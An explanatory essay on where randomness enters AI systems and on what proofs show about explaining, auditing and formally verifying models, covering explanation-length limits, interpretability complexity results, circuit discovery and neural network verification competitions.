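# Why AI systems are hard to explain, audit and make safe, whether or not their outputs are random

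## Where chance enters an AI system and what stays fixed

An artificial intelligence (AI) system takes an input, such as a loan application, a photograph or a typed question, and returns an output, such as a score, a label or a passage of text. Most current systems use machine learning. Engineers give a program many examples instead of writing the rules that lead from input to output. A training procedure then adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the program's outputs fit the examples well enough. The result is a model, which is usually part of a larger system with an interface, filters and links to other software.

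People who use AI systems, or are affected by their decisions, want explanations of particular outputs, checks by outsiders and some assurance that the systems are safe. All of this has proved hard, and randomness may be one reason. Many AI systems, especially chatbots, can return different outputs for the same input, and an output that nobody can reproduce is hard to investigate. People also struggle to explain and check systems that return the same output every time. Separating the difficulties caused by randomness from the others starts with finding where chance enters a system.

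### Deterministic, nondeterministic, stochastic

*Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (Cooper, Frankle and De Sa, 2022), written for lawyers, distinguishes "nondeterministic" from "stochastic", which people often use interchangeably. A process is nondeterministic if the same inputs can produce different outputs, and deterministic if they always produce the same output. A nondeterministic process is stochastic if probability theory can describe how its outputs vary, which is not true of every nondeterministic process.

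*The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025), an essay on copyright and AI, gives a small example. A function that capitalizes text is deterministic because it always turns "apple banana" into "APPLE BANANA". A second function returns some mixture of capitals and small letters, which may differ from one run to the next. With eleven letters, there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible results. From this description, we know only that the function is nondeterministic. If its programmer made each letter depend on a separate fair coin toss, it is also stochastic, and each result has a probability of 1 in 2,048.

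The difference matters when testing a system. Cooper and Grimmelmann imagine a system that reproduces a piece of its training data in 10% of its responses to a certain request. A tester who sends the request once will probably see nothing wrong. But because the system is stochastic, the tester can work out how many attempts are enough. If the attempts are independent, ten have about a 35% chance of missing the fault, and 29 have less than a 5% chance. The tester can't make this calculation when the variation comes from, say, an unannounced software change.

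Whether a process is deterministic also depends on what counts as its input. Computers usually get random numbers from a pseudo-random number generator rather than a physical source. This algorithm turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence that looks random, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, includes a script that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, gives both the same seed and checks that their texts are the same. They should be on an ordinary processor with matching software, even though each copy picks its words by a random draw. The process is deterministic if the seed counts as part of the input, but nondeterministic if only the user's text does. Users of a commercial service rarely control everything else that goes into a response, so it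 is more useful to count only what they send. Repeatability then means that sending the same input twice gives the same output in practice.

### Three systems

A credit scorer takes facts about a loan applicant and returns a number, which the lender compares with a cut-off. An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, "cat" or "dog" in Cooper and Grimmelmann's example. It typically computes a score for each label and returns the one with the higher score.

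The third system, a large language model (LLM), is the technology behind chatbots. It handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can produce. Cooper and Grimmelmann describe text generation as two functions joined together. The model itself takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Given "once upon a", a model with fairy tales in its training data will give "time" a high probability. A separate sampling procedure, rather than the model, then uses those probabilities to select one token. The system adds that token to the text and runs both functions again until the answer is complete.

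### Four points of entry

Chance can enter during training, which usually begins from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Training may also switch off randomly chosen parts of the network at each step, a technique known as dropout. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) follows Pham and colleagues in separating these deliberate uses of chance from variation introduced by hardware and software. Cooper, Frankle and De Sa give PyTorch as an example of a source of this second kind of variation. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, chooses the fastest way to carry out a computation while it runs, and its choices can differ between runs in ways that no probability distribution describes.

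Careful engineers can suppress most of this variation. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Chen and colleagues recorded and replayed the random choices, patched the remaining sources of variation, and reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model exactly. The paper also notes that exact repetition is generally not guaranteed if the type of processor or the software version changes.

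Training ends before the model handles its first real case. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with the credit scorer. If a developer runs the same training code many times on different subsets of the data, the runs produce many models, and each applicant has a spread of possible scores. In their hypothetical example, two applicants' spreads overlap, so some models separate the two people and others do not. The lender then picks one model, and from then on each applicant has exactly one score. That score is perfectly repeatable, but which score the applicant got is partly luck, because another run of the same code could have produced a different model.

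Chance also enters through a second route, computer arithmetic. Computers round their results, so the order of addition matters. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. Real machines keep many more digits, but they still round. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run large models split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and as *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) explains, the result depends on the order in which the machine combines the partial sums. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that in LLMs these differences shift the token probabilities before any token is drawn. The shifts are usually tiny, but they can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities, which is why an LLM's output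 can vary in practice even when nobody has asked for randomness.

LLMs have a third source of chance, because most LLM systems are designed to choose each token by a random draw. Credit scorers and image classifiers have no such step.

Finally, the service around a model can change. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers may replace a model with a new version under the same name without telling anyone. Systems that look things up can also give different outputs because a web page or database can change from one minute to the next, and Hydari and Iqbal observe that fixing the random seed does not prevent a web page from changing. These changes meet the definition of nondeterminism, which requires only that the same input produce different outputs for the user. Calling them chance stretches the word a little, since the engineer who replaced the model knows exactly what happened.

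None of these four normally affects a trained credit scorer when it makes a decision. Its training is finished and it doesn't sample tokens. It is usually small enough for one processor to do the same sums in the same order each time, and a lender has good reason to replace it only on known dates. The credit scorer is therefore a natural control case, because if people cannot explain its decisions, or cannot establish that it treats applicants properly, random output is not the cause. The image classifier is close to this, but if it is a large neural network on a GPU, its scores may differ in their last digits between runs. This changes the label only when the scores for "cat" and "dog" are almost equal.

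### The computation and the draw

The LLM is the harder case, because chance does shape what its users see. Hydari and Iqbal examine one step of its computation. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a vector. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector, set during training. To get a token's raw score, the model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and adds a learned constant for that token. Raw scores can be negative and need not add up to any fixed total. If the weights, the text and the order of the arithmetic stay the same, so do the scores. Dropout does not change this, since engineers normally turn it off after training.

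A formula then converts the raw scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the raw score of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much is left to chance, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where exp is the exponential function and the sum below the line runs over the whole vocabulary. Take a vocabulary of only three tokens, A, B and C, with raw scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5 the division by T doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0, and A's share grows at the expense of the others.

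| Temperature | Token A (score 2) | Token B (score 1) | Token C (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Greedy decoding | always | never | never |

(Because of rounding, some rows add up to slightly more than 1.)

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. People also call it temperature zero, although the formula divides by T and so does not allow T = 0. Software that accepts the setting usually just skips the random draw. If two tokens tie exactly, a fixed rule picks one, typically the one that comes earlier in the vocabulary.

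At any other temperature, the system generates a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and makes its selection according to where the number falls. At temperature 1, a number below 0.67 selects A, one from 0.67 to about 0.91 selects B, and anything higher selects C, so 0.70 selects B. At temperature 0.5, the same number selects A, because A's range now extends to 0.87. The raw scores and their order are the same at both temperatures.

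Everything the model has learned therefore takes effect before the draw. Suppose the system produces B and somebody asks why. Part of the answer is that the random number was 0.70, and there is nothing more to find out about that part. The other part is why B had a probability of 0.24, which depends on the weights, possibly billions of them. Greedy decoding removes the random number, but explaining the output still requires explaining how the weights produced the probabilities.

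The draw can still do harm. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-service agent, an LLM that can take actions as well as write, handling a refund request. With their invented scores and a temperature of 1, the agent looks up the order in about 64% of runs, passes the case to a human in 20%, asks a question in 14% and denies the request in 2%. Someone who watched it handle the request ten times could easily never see a denial. Each token also becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next, so one unusual draw early on can change the rest of the run. Under greedy decoding, if nothing else in the service changed, the same agent would look up the order every time, and a single run would show what it does with that particular message.

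### Transparency, interpretability, audit and safety assurance

Complaints that an AI system is a "black box" conflate several things people may want from it, including transparency and interpretability. Transparency is how much outsiders are told about a system, its data and its use. Interpretability is how far people can understand why a model produces its outputs. A system can have one without the other. A lender might score applicants with a one-page table of points but keep the table secret, so the scorer is easy to interpret but not transparent at all. Another lender might publish every weight of a large neural network, and readers would still understand little about why it produces its scores.

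In an audit, someone other than a system's builders checks it against stated requirements. An auditor could test whether a credit scorer wrongly rejects women more often than men by using inputs, decisions and later repayments, without understanding the scorer's weights. Safety assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. It depends on the use as much as on the model, since an image classifier that is good enough for sorting holiday pictures may be far from good enough for steering a car.

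Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) gives three reasons why outsiders find machine-learning systems opaque. First, companies and governments keep systems secret on purpose. Second, most people lack the technical knowledge to read code or follow the mathematics. Third, the scale and form of learned models do not match the way people reason, so even experts with full access can fail to follow how a model produced a result. Cooper and Grimmelmann illustrate this third problem by imagining a generative model's weights printed on paper. The pages would fill a fair-sized research library, and no reader could find a particular fact in them, because a model can spread what it has learned over many weights and each weight may serve many purposes.

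None of Burrell's three sources of opacity involves chance. A secret credit scorer is still secret if it gives the same score every time, and a network with a billion weights still has a billion under greedy decoding. However, Burrell's list is a classification and predates the general use of chatbots, so it can't settle whether chance adds a difficulty of its own. Cooper, Frankle and De Sa think it does. They argue that nondeterminism makes machine-learning code hard to regulate, because under the law like cases should have like outcomes and somebody should answer for the exceptions. They treat explanation as a separate problem, and write that people can see every input and output of a model and still not understand how one leads to the other. That is as true of a credit scorer with fixed outputs as of a chatbot. If every AI system's outputs became repeatable tomorrow, which difficulties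 of explaining, auditing and assuring these systems would remain?

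## What has been proved about explaining a model

Mathematical proofs that cover deterministic models can settle part of this question without tests on a working system. Researchers have proved limits on how short a complete explanation can be. They have also proved that a computer can take impractically long to answer narrow questions about a single decision.

### The shortest complete explanation

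*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) defines an AI system as one that computes its output from an input and a string of random numbers. This covers both credit scorers and chatbots. A chatbot uses a few random numbers for each token, while a deterministic system is the special case in which the string is empty. Explaining a system here means explaining the probability Q(y|x) that it returns output y for input x, not the individual random draws. If the system is deterministic, one output has probability 1 and all the others have probability 0.

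An explanation is a text, and it is "completely faithful" if some fixed program can calculate those probabilities from it to any precision. By this standard, the code and weights of a published model are a completely faithful explanation of it. Suzuki and Wang prove that under certain conditions every such explanation is long. Their proof uses two ideas from information theory.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an output y given an input x, written C(y|x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces y from x. Suzuki and Wang mention the string "01" repeated a million times. It is two million characters long, but one line of code prints it, so its complexity is tiny. A long record of coin tosses usually can't be shortened this way, so the shortest program that prints it more or less contains the whole record.

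Perplexity measures how well a model predicts. If y is the correct output for input x, and the model gives it probability Q(y|x), the perplexity is 1/Q(y|x). Its base-2 logarithm expresses it in bits, so a probability of 1/8 gives 3 bits and a probability of 1 gives 0.

Now suppose that somebody has a completely faithful explanation e and wants to send y to a colleague who has the same explanation. Both can calculate the probabilities. They divide a line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible output, and make each segment as long as its output is probable. The sender then needs only enough binary digits to point to a place inside y's segment, which takes about −log₂ Q(y|x) digits. The explanation, the digits and a fixed decoding program together make up a program that produces y. It cannot be shorter than the shortest program that does so, and therefore

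−log₂ Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Here |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, and L is the largest number of bits any character takes, which is 7 for plain English text. The third term accounts for marking where the explanation ends. The constant c is the same for every system, input and output. The model's prediction error plus the length of the explanation must be at least roughly as large as the complexity of the right output. The same holds on average over all the inputs a system receives.

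Four conditions therefore conflict: the task is complex (C(y|x) is large on average), the system performs well (its perplexity is low), the explanation is completely faithful, and the explanation is short enough for a person to understand. When the first two hold, the inequality requires a completely faithful explanation to be long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should give up complete faithfulness, and that those who govern AI should assume that explanations will always be incomplete.

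### How long is long?

The conclusion is stronger than the inequality. A program can always contain y and print it, so C(y|x) never exceeds the length of y by more than a small constant, and the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the output. The table uses Suzuki and Wang's figure of 4.6 characters per English word and leaves out spaces, the constant and the small logarithmic term.

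| Output | Size in bits | Longest explanation the inequality can require |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit credit score | 21 | 3 characters |
| Chatbot answer of 100 words | 3,220 | 100 words |
| Picture of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels at 24 bits each | 25,165,824 | about 780,000 words |

A book of 80,000 words comes to about 2.6 million bits, or 800 times what the inequality could require for the chatbot's answer. For a whole system, Suzuki and Wang show only that an explanation must be at least about as long as the longest one needed for any single input. They do not show that the lengths add up. If no answer runs to more than 1,000 words, the theorem does not rule out a book, or even a pamphlet, that explains the chatbot completely. The theorem has no practical force for the credit scorer. "The score is 612" is a completely faithful explanation of one applicant's result in the theorem's sense, although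 it gives no reason for the score.

The picture is as large as about ten books, so here the theorem could in principle rule out a book-length explanation. It does so only if no much shorter program could produce the picture and the model gave that exact picture a high probability. Image generators rarely meet the second condition, because countless pictures would satisfy a request for a cat and even an excellent model gives each one a minute probability. The perplexity term is then so large that the inequality sets little or no minimum length for the explanation.

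Suzuki and Wang discuss a version of this problem in their appendix. If they replace Kolmogorov complexity with entropy, which measures how unpredictable the right output is on average, the inequality no longer implies anything about the length of explanations, because every model's perplexity is at least as high as the entropy and so satisfies the inequality alone. To show that their own version can require a long explanation, they construct a task with no randomness. It has a single input and a single right output, which is a long string without any pattern. A system that always returns this string has no prediction error, and its explanation must be about as long as the string.

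Perplexity is also an awkward measure for deterministic systems. A chatbot under greedy decoding gives probability 1 to one answer and 0 to every other. If it misses the right answer on even one input, its perplexity for that input is infinite, and so is its average perplexity. The averaged inequality then holds for any explanation. The constant c is another weak point because its size depends on the program that reads the explanation. A program with more built-in knowledge can work with shorter explanations, and c changes to allow for this.

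The complete explanations people actually have are far longer than anything in the table. Suzuki and Wang consider a model with 7 billion weights, small by 2026 standards, and store each weight in 8 bits, for a total of 56 billion bits. A person who read at the average speed of 238 words a minute and never slept would get through about 4 billion bits a year and need about 14 years to finish. Whether a much shorter complete explanation exists is an open question. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that none does, because nobody could generate good text before large models, but they add that no calculation can confirm this.

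### Questions about one decision

A rejected loan applicant wants to know what decided her case and what she could change. She does not need a complete explanation of the model that scored her. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) states such questions precisely and works out how hard they are to answer for different models. Every model it considers takes a list of yes-or-no features and always returns the same yes-or-no decision for the same list.

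Take a lender that looks at three features. A steady income earns 2 points, a clean repayment record 1 point and a guarantor 1 point, and the lender approves anyone with at least 3 points. Our applicant has a steady income, a missed payment and no guarantor. She has 2 points, so the lender rejects her. Barceló and colleagues' questions then look like this:

- What is the smallest number of features she would have to change to get a different decision? The answer is one, since either a guarantor or a clean record would be enough.
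- What is the smallest set of facts about her that guarantees the rejection, whatever the other features are? This is a minimum "sufficient reason". Here it consists of the missed payment and the lack of a guarantor, because a steady income alone brings only 2 points. Neither fact is sufficient without the other.
- Is a proposed set of facts a sufficient reason? Her missed payment alone is not, because someone with a missed payment, a steady income and a guarantor would get the loan.
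- If some features are fixed, how many of the possible applicants get approval? Among the four possible applicants with a steady income, three do.

With three features, you can list all eight possible applicants and read off the answers. With fifty, there are more than a thousand trillion applicants, so a computer needs a better method than listing them. Barceló and colleagues ask when such a method exists. They compare decision diagrams, linear classifiers and neural networks with several layers. A decision diagram, such as a decision tree, reaches a verdict through a series of yes-or-no questions. The points table above is a linear classifier.

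| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check a proposed reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Count approvals | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which computer scientists treat as manageable. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a polynomial method that always finds one, and most experts believe there is none. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a counterexample. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem would still involve an NP-type search even if another machine could instantly answer every NP question. #P-complete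 problems involve counting solutions, and experts think they are harder still.

The points table shows why the smallest change is easy to find for a linear classifier. The computer ranks the possible changes by how many points each would add and makes the largest ones first until the total reaches 3. This works because each feature adds the same points whatever the others are. In a multilayer network, the effect of one feature can depend on all the rest. Barceló and colleagues prove that such networks can reproduce any logical circuit, and construct networks in which finding the smallest change would solve a well-known hard problem about graphs.

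The results only partly support the common opinion that simple models are easy to explain. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, which have a reputation for being readable. Counting is hard for linear classifiers, but a computer can approximate the count efficiently, and it can find the exact number in reasonable time if the weights are small whole numbers, as they are in a typical points table. Under standard assumptions, neither is possible for multilayer networks. Depth also seems to matter. Barceló and colleagues show, on an unproved but widely held assumption, that for networks whose weights have few digits, the smallest change is harder to find with 36 layers than with 6.

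All these models are deterministic, so the hardness does not come from randomness in their outputs. Allowing random outputs could not make the questions easier, because a method that answered them for every nondeterministic model would also answer them for deterministic models, which are a special case.

It is less clear how much we can learn about human understanding from these results. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computing time is the right definition of interpretability, and whether decision diagrams or linear classifiers rank higher depends on the question asked. A person might also follow a decision tree easily without ever asking for the *smallest* sufficient reason.

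### Realistic cases and average cases

A sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of the remaining features, including absurd ones. If the features are age and years in work, a reason might fail only because of an imaginary 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) shows that excluding such cases can make the computer's task harder. In the paper's example, a decision tree sorts small images into "0" and "1". If all combinations of pixels are allowed, a computer can find, in polynomial time, a sufficient reason from which no pixel can be dropped. Restricting the alternatives to real images of these digits requires a second model that recognizes them. That model may be much more complicated than the tree, and the problem becomes NP-hard, or at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

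Explanations can also allow exceptions. Instead of facts that guarantee a rejection, the applicant might accept facts that make rejection 95% likely among people who share them. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) examines explanations of this kind. The probability comes from which of those people is chosen, and the model still gives each one a fixed decision.

Adding a true fact to one of these reasons can make it a worse explanation, as the points table shows. Suppose all eight combinations of features are equally common. The lender rejects five of the eight, so with no facts fixed the chance of rejection is 0.63. If we fix our applicant's steady income, the chance falls to 0.25, because three of the four combinations with a steady income get the loan. Adding her missed payment raises it to 0.5, and adding the missing guarantor raises it to 1. A computer therefore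 cannot simply drop facts one at a time and stop when the probability becomes too low, since dropping another might raise it again.

Explanations are easier to compute when they are judged by an average over all applicants. This average is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant gets the same decision as another who has the same values on the fixed features. It is about 0.53 with no features fixed and about 0.81 with income fixed. Bassan and colleagues prove that the average never falls when a feature is added to the explanation. A computer can therefore find, in polynomial time, a set of features that reaches a chosen average and from which no feature can be dropped. This works even for a neural network, provided the average is taken over a fixed collection of recorded cases. Bassan and colleagues also prove that a computer can find a set whose size is within a constant factor of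 the smallest such set.

The corresponding problems for a single applicant are NP-hard, and even a guaranteed approximation is intractable. Similar hardness results exist for tree ensembles, which combine the votes of many decision trees. So a regulator may get a provable answer in reasonable time about which features generally drive a lender's decisions, but explaining why a particular applicant was rejected remains hard.

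Many practical tools give each feature a score for its share in a decision instead of answering exact questions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, 2024) covers these methods. Suzuki and Wang point out that its theorems apply to feature attribution, not to explanations in general. Bassan and colleagues cite the theorems to support the complaint that attribution scores often give people little to act on.

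### Proofs about circuits inside a network

Hardness results of this kind concern the worst case. They show that no fast method is likely to work for every network, but a particular lender's network may be one of the easy ones. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this and call for an analysis that identifies what makes models hard to explain in practice. Work on the internals of neural networks gives some idea of whether networks used in practice are easier to explain than the worst case.

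Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the parts of a network that produce a particular behavior, which together are called a circuit. They usually test a circuit by switching off the rest of the network, for instance by setting the other parts' outputs to zero, and checking whether the circuit still gives nearly the same results as the full network. Smaller circuits are easier to understand, so researchers try to remove as much as possible.

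Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham analyzed the difficulty of this search in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). They introduced a modest goal, the "quasi-minimal" circuit, which contains at least one part it cannot work without. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare how much computation this goal and stricter ones require. The number of tests needed to find a quasi-minimal circuit grows only with the logarithm of the number of parts, so a network of 1,000 parts needs on the order of 10 tests. Their procedure for finding a circuit in which every part is necessary may take on the order of a million.

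Even that circuit need not be the smallest, or the only one. Hadad and colleagues construct a toy network of six parts that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and always outputs the second. One part copies the second input and is a faithful circuit by itself. Two other parts form another faithful circuit. One passes on the first input and the other computes whether the two inputs differ, which is enough to recover the second input. Removing any part from either circuit makes it fail, yet the two circuits describe different ways of getting the result. The network is deterministic, but it still has no unique explanation of this kind.

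Hadad and colleagues then looked for circuits in image models trained on four datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and TaxiNet, a real-world dataset common in this line of research. They wanted a guarantee for every input in a small neighborhood around a sample of inputs, whereas the usual approach tests a circuit only on the sample itself. They connected the full network and a copy of the circuit to the same input, then used a verifier, a program that proves statements about all inputs in a range, to check whether the two outputs always stayed within a set tolerance of each other. Starting from the full network, they removed one part at a time and kept each removal only if the proof still succeeded.

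| Images | Circuits from sampling that held throughout the neighborhood | Average parts, sampling | Average parts, with proof | Average time, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the circuits with a proof held, and they were only slightly larger than those found by sampling. Most of the sampled circuits failed on images slightly different from the ones they had passed on, so running the same images again would not have revealed the failures. Hadad and colleagues found a similar weakness when they varied the values of the switched-off parts instead of the images. Depending on the collection, 33% to 63% of the circuits found with the usual fixed values held up, compared with all of those with a proof.

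These results partly support the reply about worst cases. Finding the smallest circuit involves an NP-complete problem, but existing software often solves it quickly, and in some runs Hadad and colleagues showed that a circuit was as small as possible. Most of the computing time goes to the proofs, because each attempted removal needs a new one and each proof is itself a hard problem. The sampling method took less than a second on average for each collection, while finding a proved circuit of about 19 image filters took 50 minutes, and its guarantee covered only inputs close to one batch of pictures. The networks come from standard benchmarks for verifiers, and none is a language model. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to work on larger networks as verifiers improve, but they acknowledge that today's verifiers are still limited on state-of-the-art models.

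## What has been proved about checking a model for faults

One bad output shows that a model has a fault. Showing that it has no fault of a certain kind is harder, because tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried. Formal verification, which Hadad and colleagues used to check their circuits, aims to prove that a stated property holds for every input in a region. A verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output breaks the property. It finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

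### On and off

Most of the networks in this research consist of units that add up weighted inputs and then apply a simple rule called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A unit is "on" if the sum is positive, in which case it passes the sum on unchanged, and "off" if the sum is negative, in which case it returns 0. Once you know which units are on, the whole network reduces to one linear formula, which a computer can check quickly, but different inputs switch on different units.

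Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use a toy network with one input, x, and two ReLU units, whose output always equals its input. One way to build it is to feed x to unit A and −x to unit B, and then subtract B's result from A's. Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 2 when x lies between −1 and 2. Two units have four on-off patterns:

- Only A is on. The output is x, which is at most 2.
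- Only B is on. The output is 0 − (−x) = x, which is negative here.
- Both are on. This cannot happen, because x and −x are never both positive.
- Both are off. This happens only at x = 0, and the output is 0.

A property of a ReLU network is proved if it holds for every possible pattern of active and inactive units. A network with 300 ReLU units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 2 followed by 90 zeros, and no computer could check them one by one. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that is fast for every network probably does not exist. These networks are deterministic, and the difficulty comes from the number of patterns.

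Many patterns do not matter, like the impossible one in the toy network. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, starts with a guess that may violate some of the ReLU rules, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only when it has to. They tried it on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units, takes in the speeds and courses of two aircraft, and advises either a turn or "clear of conflict". They proved, among other things, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never if it is close and on a collision course. Earlier specialized tools had handled only 10 to 20 units in a single layer.

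### What verifiers attempt in 2026

Researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 verifiers and 3,618 problems, of which 186 still use the aircraft networks. The original runs on these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 rules allowed 116 seconds for each of the 186 problems.

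| Network | Parameters (learned numbers) | What the verifier has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers with safety certificates | 1,000 to 4,000 | The system stays safe from every state in a bounded space |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice is right for whole ranges of speeds and positions |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a change of 1/255 in every pixel value |
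| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one and all of the pixels |

The largest network is about 10,000 times the size of an aircraft network, but the property is much narrower, covering only altered versions of one picture at a time. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) also list VGGNet16 as the largest network in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, so the upper limit did not visibly rise in a year. The vision transformers are the same kind of network as LLMs, but they were cut down to two or three layers because larger ones are so hard to verify. These small models label only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly, and an LLM with 7 billion weights is about 90,000 times their size.

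A problem can be in the competition even if no tool can solve it. Kaulen separately tested α,β-CROWN, the winning tool in both years, which gives some idea of success rates. He trained six image classifiers with methods meant to make them provably robust, and gave the tool 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 pictures per classifier. The tool could prove robustness for many pictures, but the classifier with the most proofs was not the most accurate one. One classifier labeled 83.5% of the pictures correctly. For 66.0%, the tool also proved that no change of up to 2/255 in the pixel values would alter the correct label, and for 6.6% it ran out of time. A wider network was more accurate, at 85.4%, but the tool proved robustness for only 60.3% of the pictures and ran out of time on 14.3%. When Kaulen trained the first design to withstand changes of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 57.2% and the share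 of pictures with proofs fell to 35.5%.

Rounding also limits what the proofs cover. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round, so an input near the boundary may break a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. The 2026 organizers therefore reran every claimed counterexample with fixed software versions. If an output came within 0.0001 of breaking the property, the tool still earned its points, but the result could not refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the verdicts repeatable but not necessarily valid for every implementation. Repeatable verdicts are enough to settle a dispute between two competitors, but a customer whose computer adds the numbers in another order can't conclude from them that the proof covers exactly what that computer does.

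Verifiers can also have bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and the organizers include 100 artificial problems with known answers to catch faulty tools.

### When the output is partly random

Unless the software excludes unlikely tokens, an LLM at temperature 1 has some chance of producing any text, because the formula that turns raw scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. A proof therefore can't show that the model will never produce harmful text. It has to bound the probability instead, for example by showing that the chance of an unsafe answer is at most one in a million for every request in the region.

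Ordinary verifiers can sometimes avoid calculating probabilities by treating the random numbers as extra inputs. In one set of competition problems, a generator produces a picture of a road from a requested distance to the car ahead and four random numbers. A second network then estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier has to show that the estimate stays close to the requested distance for every combination of inputs within small ranges. If it succeeds, no random numbers in those ranges can cause the fault. This is a stronger result than a bound on the fault's probability, but the proof may fail because of a single combination that would almost never occur.

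The exact probability of a bad output is the share of random draws that lead to one. If the system makes 100 coin tosses, this is the number of bad sequences divided by 2¹⁰⁰. Barceló and colleagues' results on counting suggest that calculating it is harder than finding one bad input. Greedy decoding would remove this difficulty, which chance adds, but the NP-complete search for a bad input would remain.

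Two of the competition's tools, NNV and n2v, can use conformal prediction, a statistical method that samples inputs. It takes less computation and works on larger networks, but gives only probabilistic guarantees. The networks are still deterministic, and the uncertainty comes from randomness in which inputs the tool samples.

Even with a bound, people still have to decide what rate of unsafe answers is acceptable. At one in a million, a service that gives ten million answers a day should expect about ten unsafe ones daily. People also have to define "unsafe" precisely enough for a computer to check. Making the outputs repeatable would remove only the need to choose an acceptable rate.

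### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to base AI safety in general on proofs, an approach known as "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts: a mathematical model of the world in which the AI system acts, a specification of which outcomes are safe, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't.

The aircraft networks are the strongest evidence for this. Nobody had to understand what the 300 units represent to prove that the network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain dangerous situations. The proof covers flight situations that no tester would have thought of, and it would be just as valid for a network whose workings were hidden. A large system that can't be verified might not need its own proof if engineers can place a small verified component between it and the world to block unsafe actions.

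Sasaki (2026) explains that the ARCH-COMP competition checks networks inside a control loop, where each output affects the next input, whereas VNN-COMP checks the network alone. The safety-certificate problems in VNN-COMP partly close this gap by combining the controller and a description of how the system moves into a single network. A successful proof then covers every state in a bounded space, although the tasks have only two to six variables.

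Such a proof is only as reliable as its model of the world. In one competition problem, a small neural network approximates the physics of a drone, so even a perfect proof applies only to the approximation. Engineers can at least fly the drone and measure how far its behavior differs from the network's predictions.

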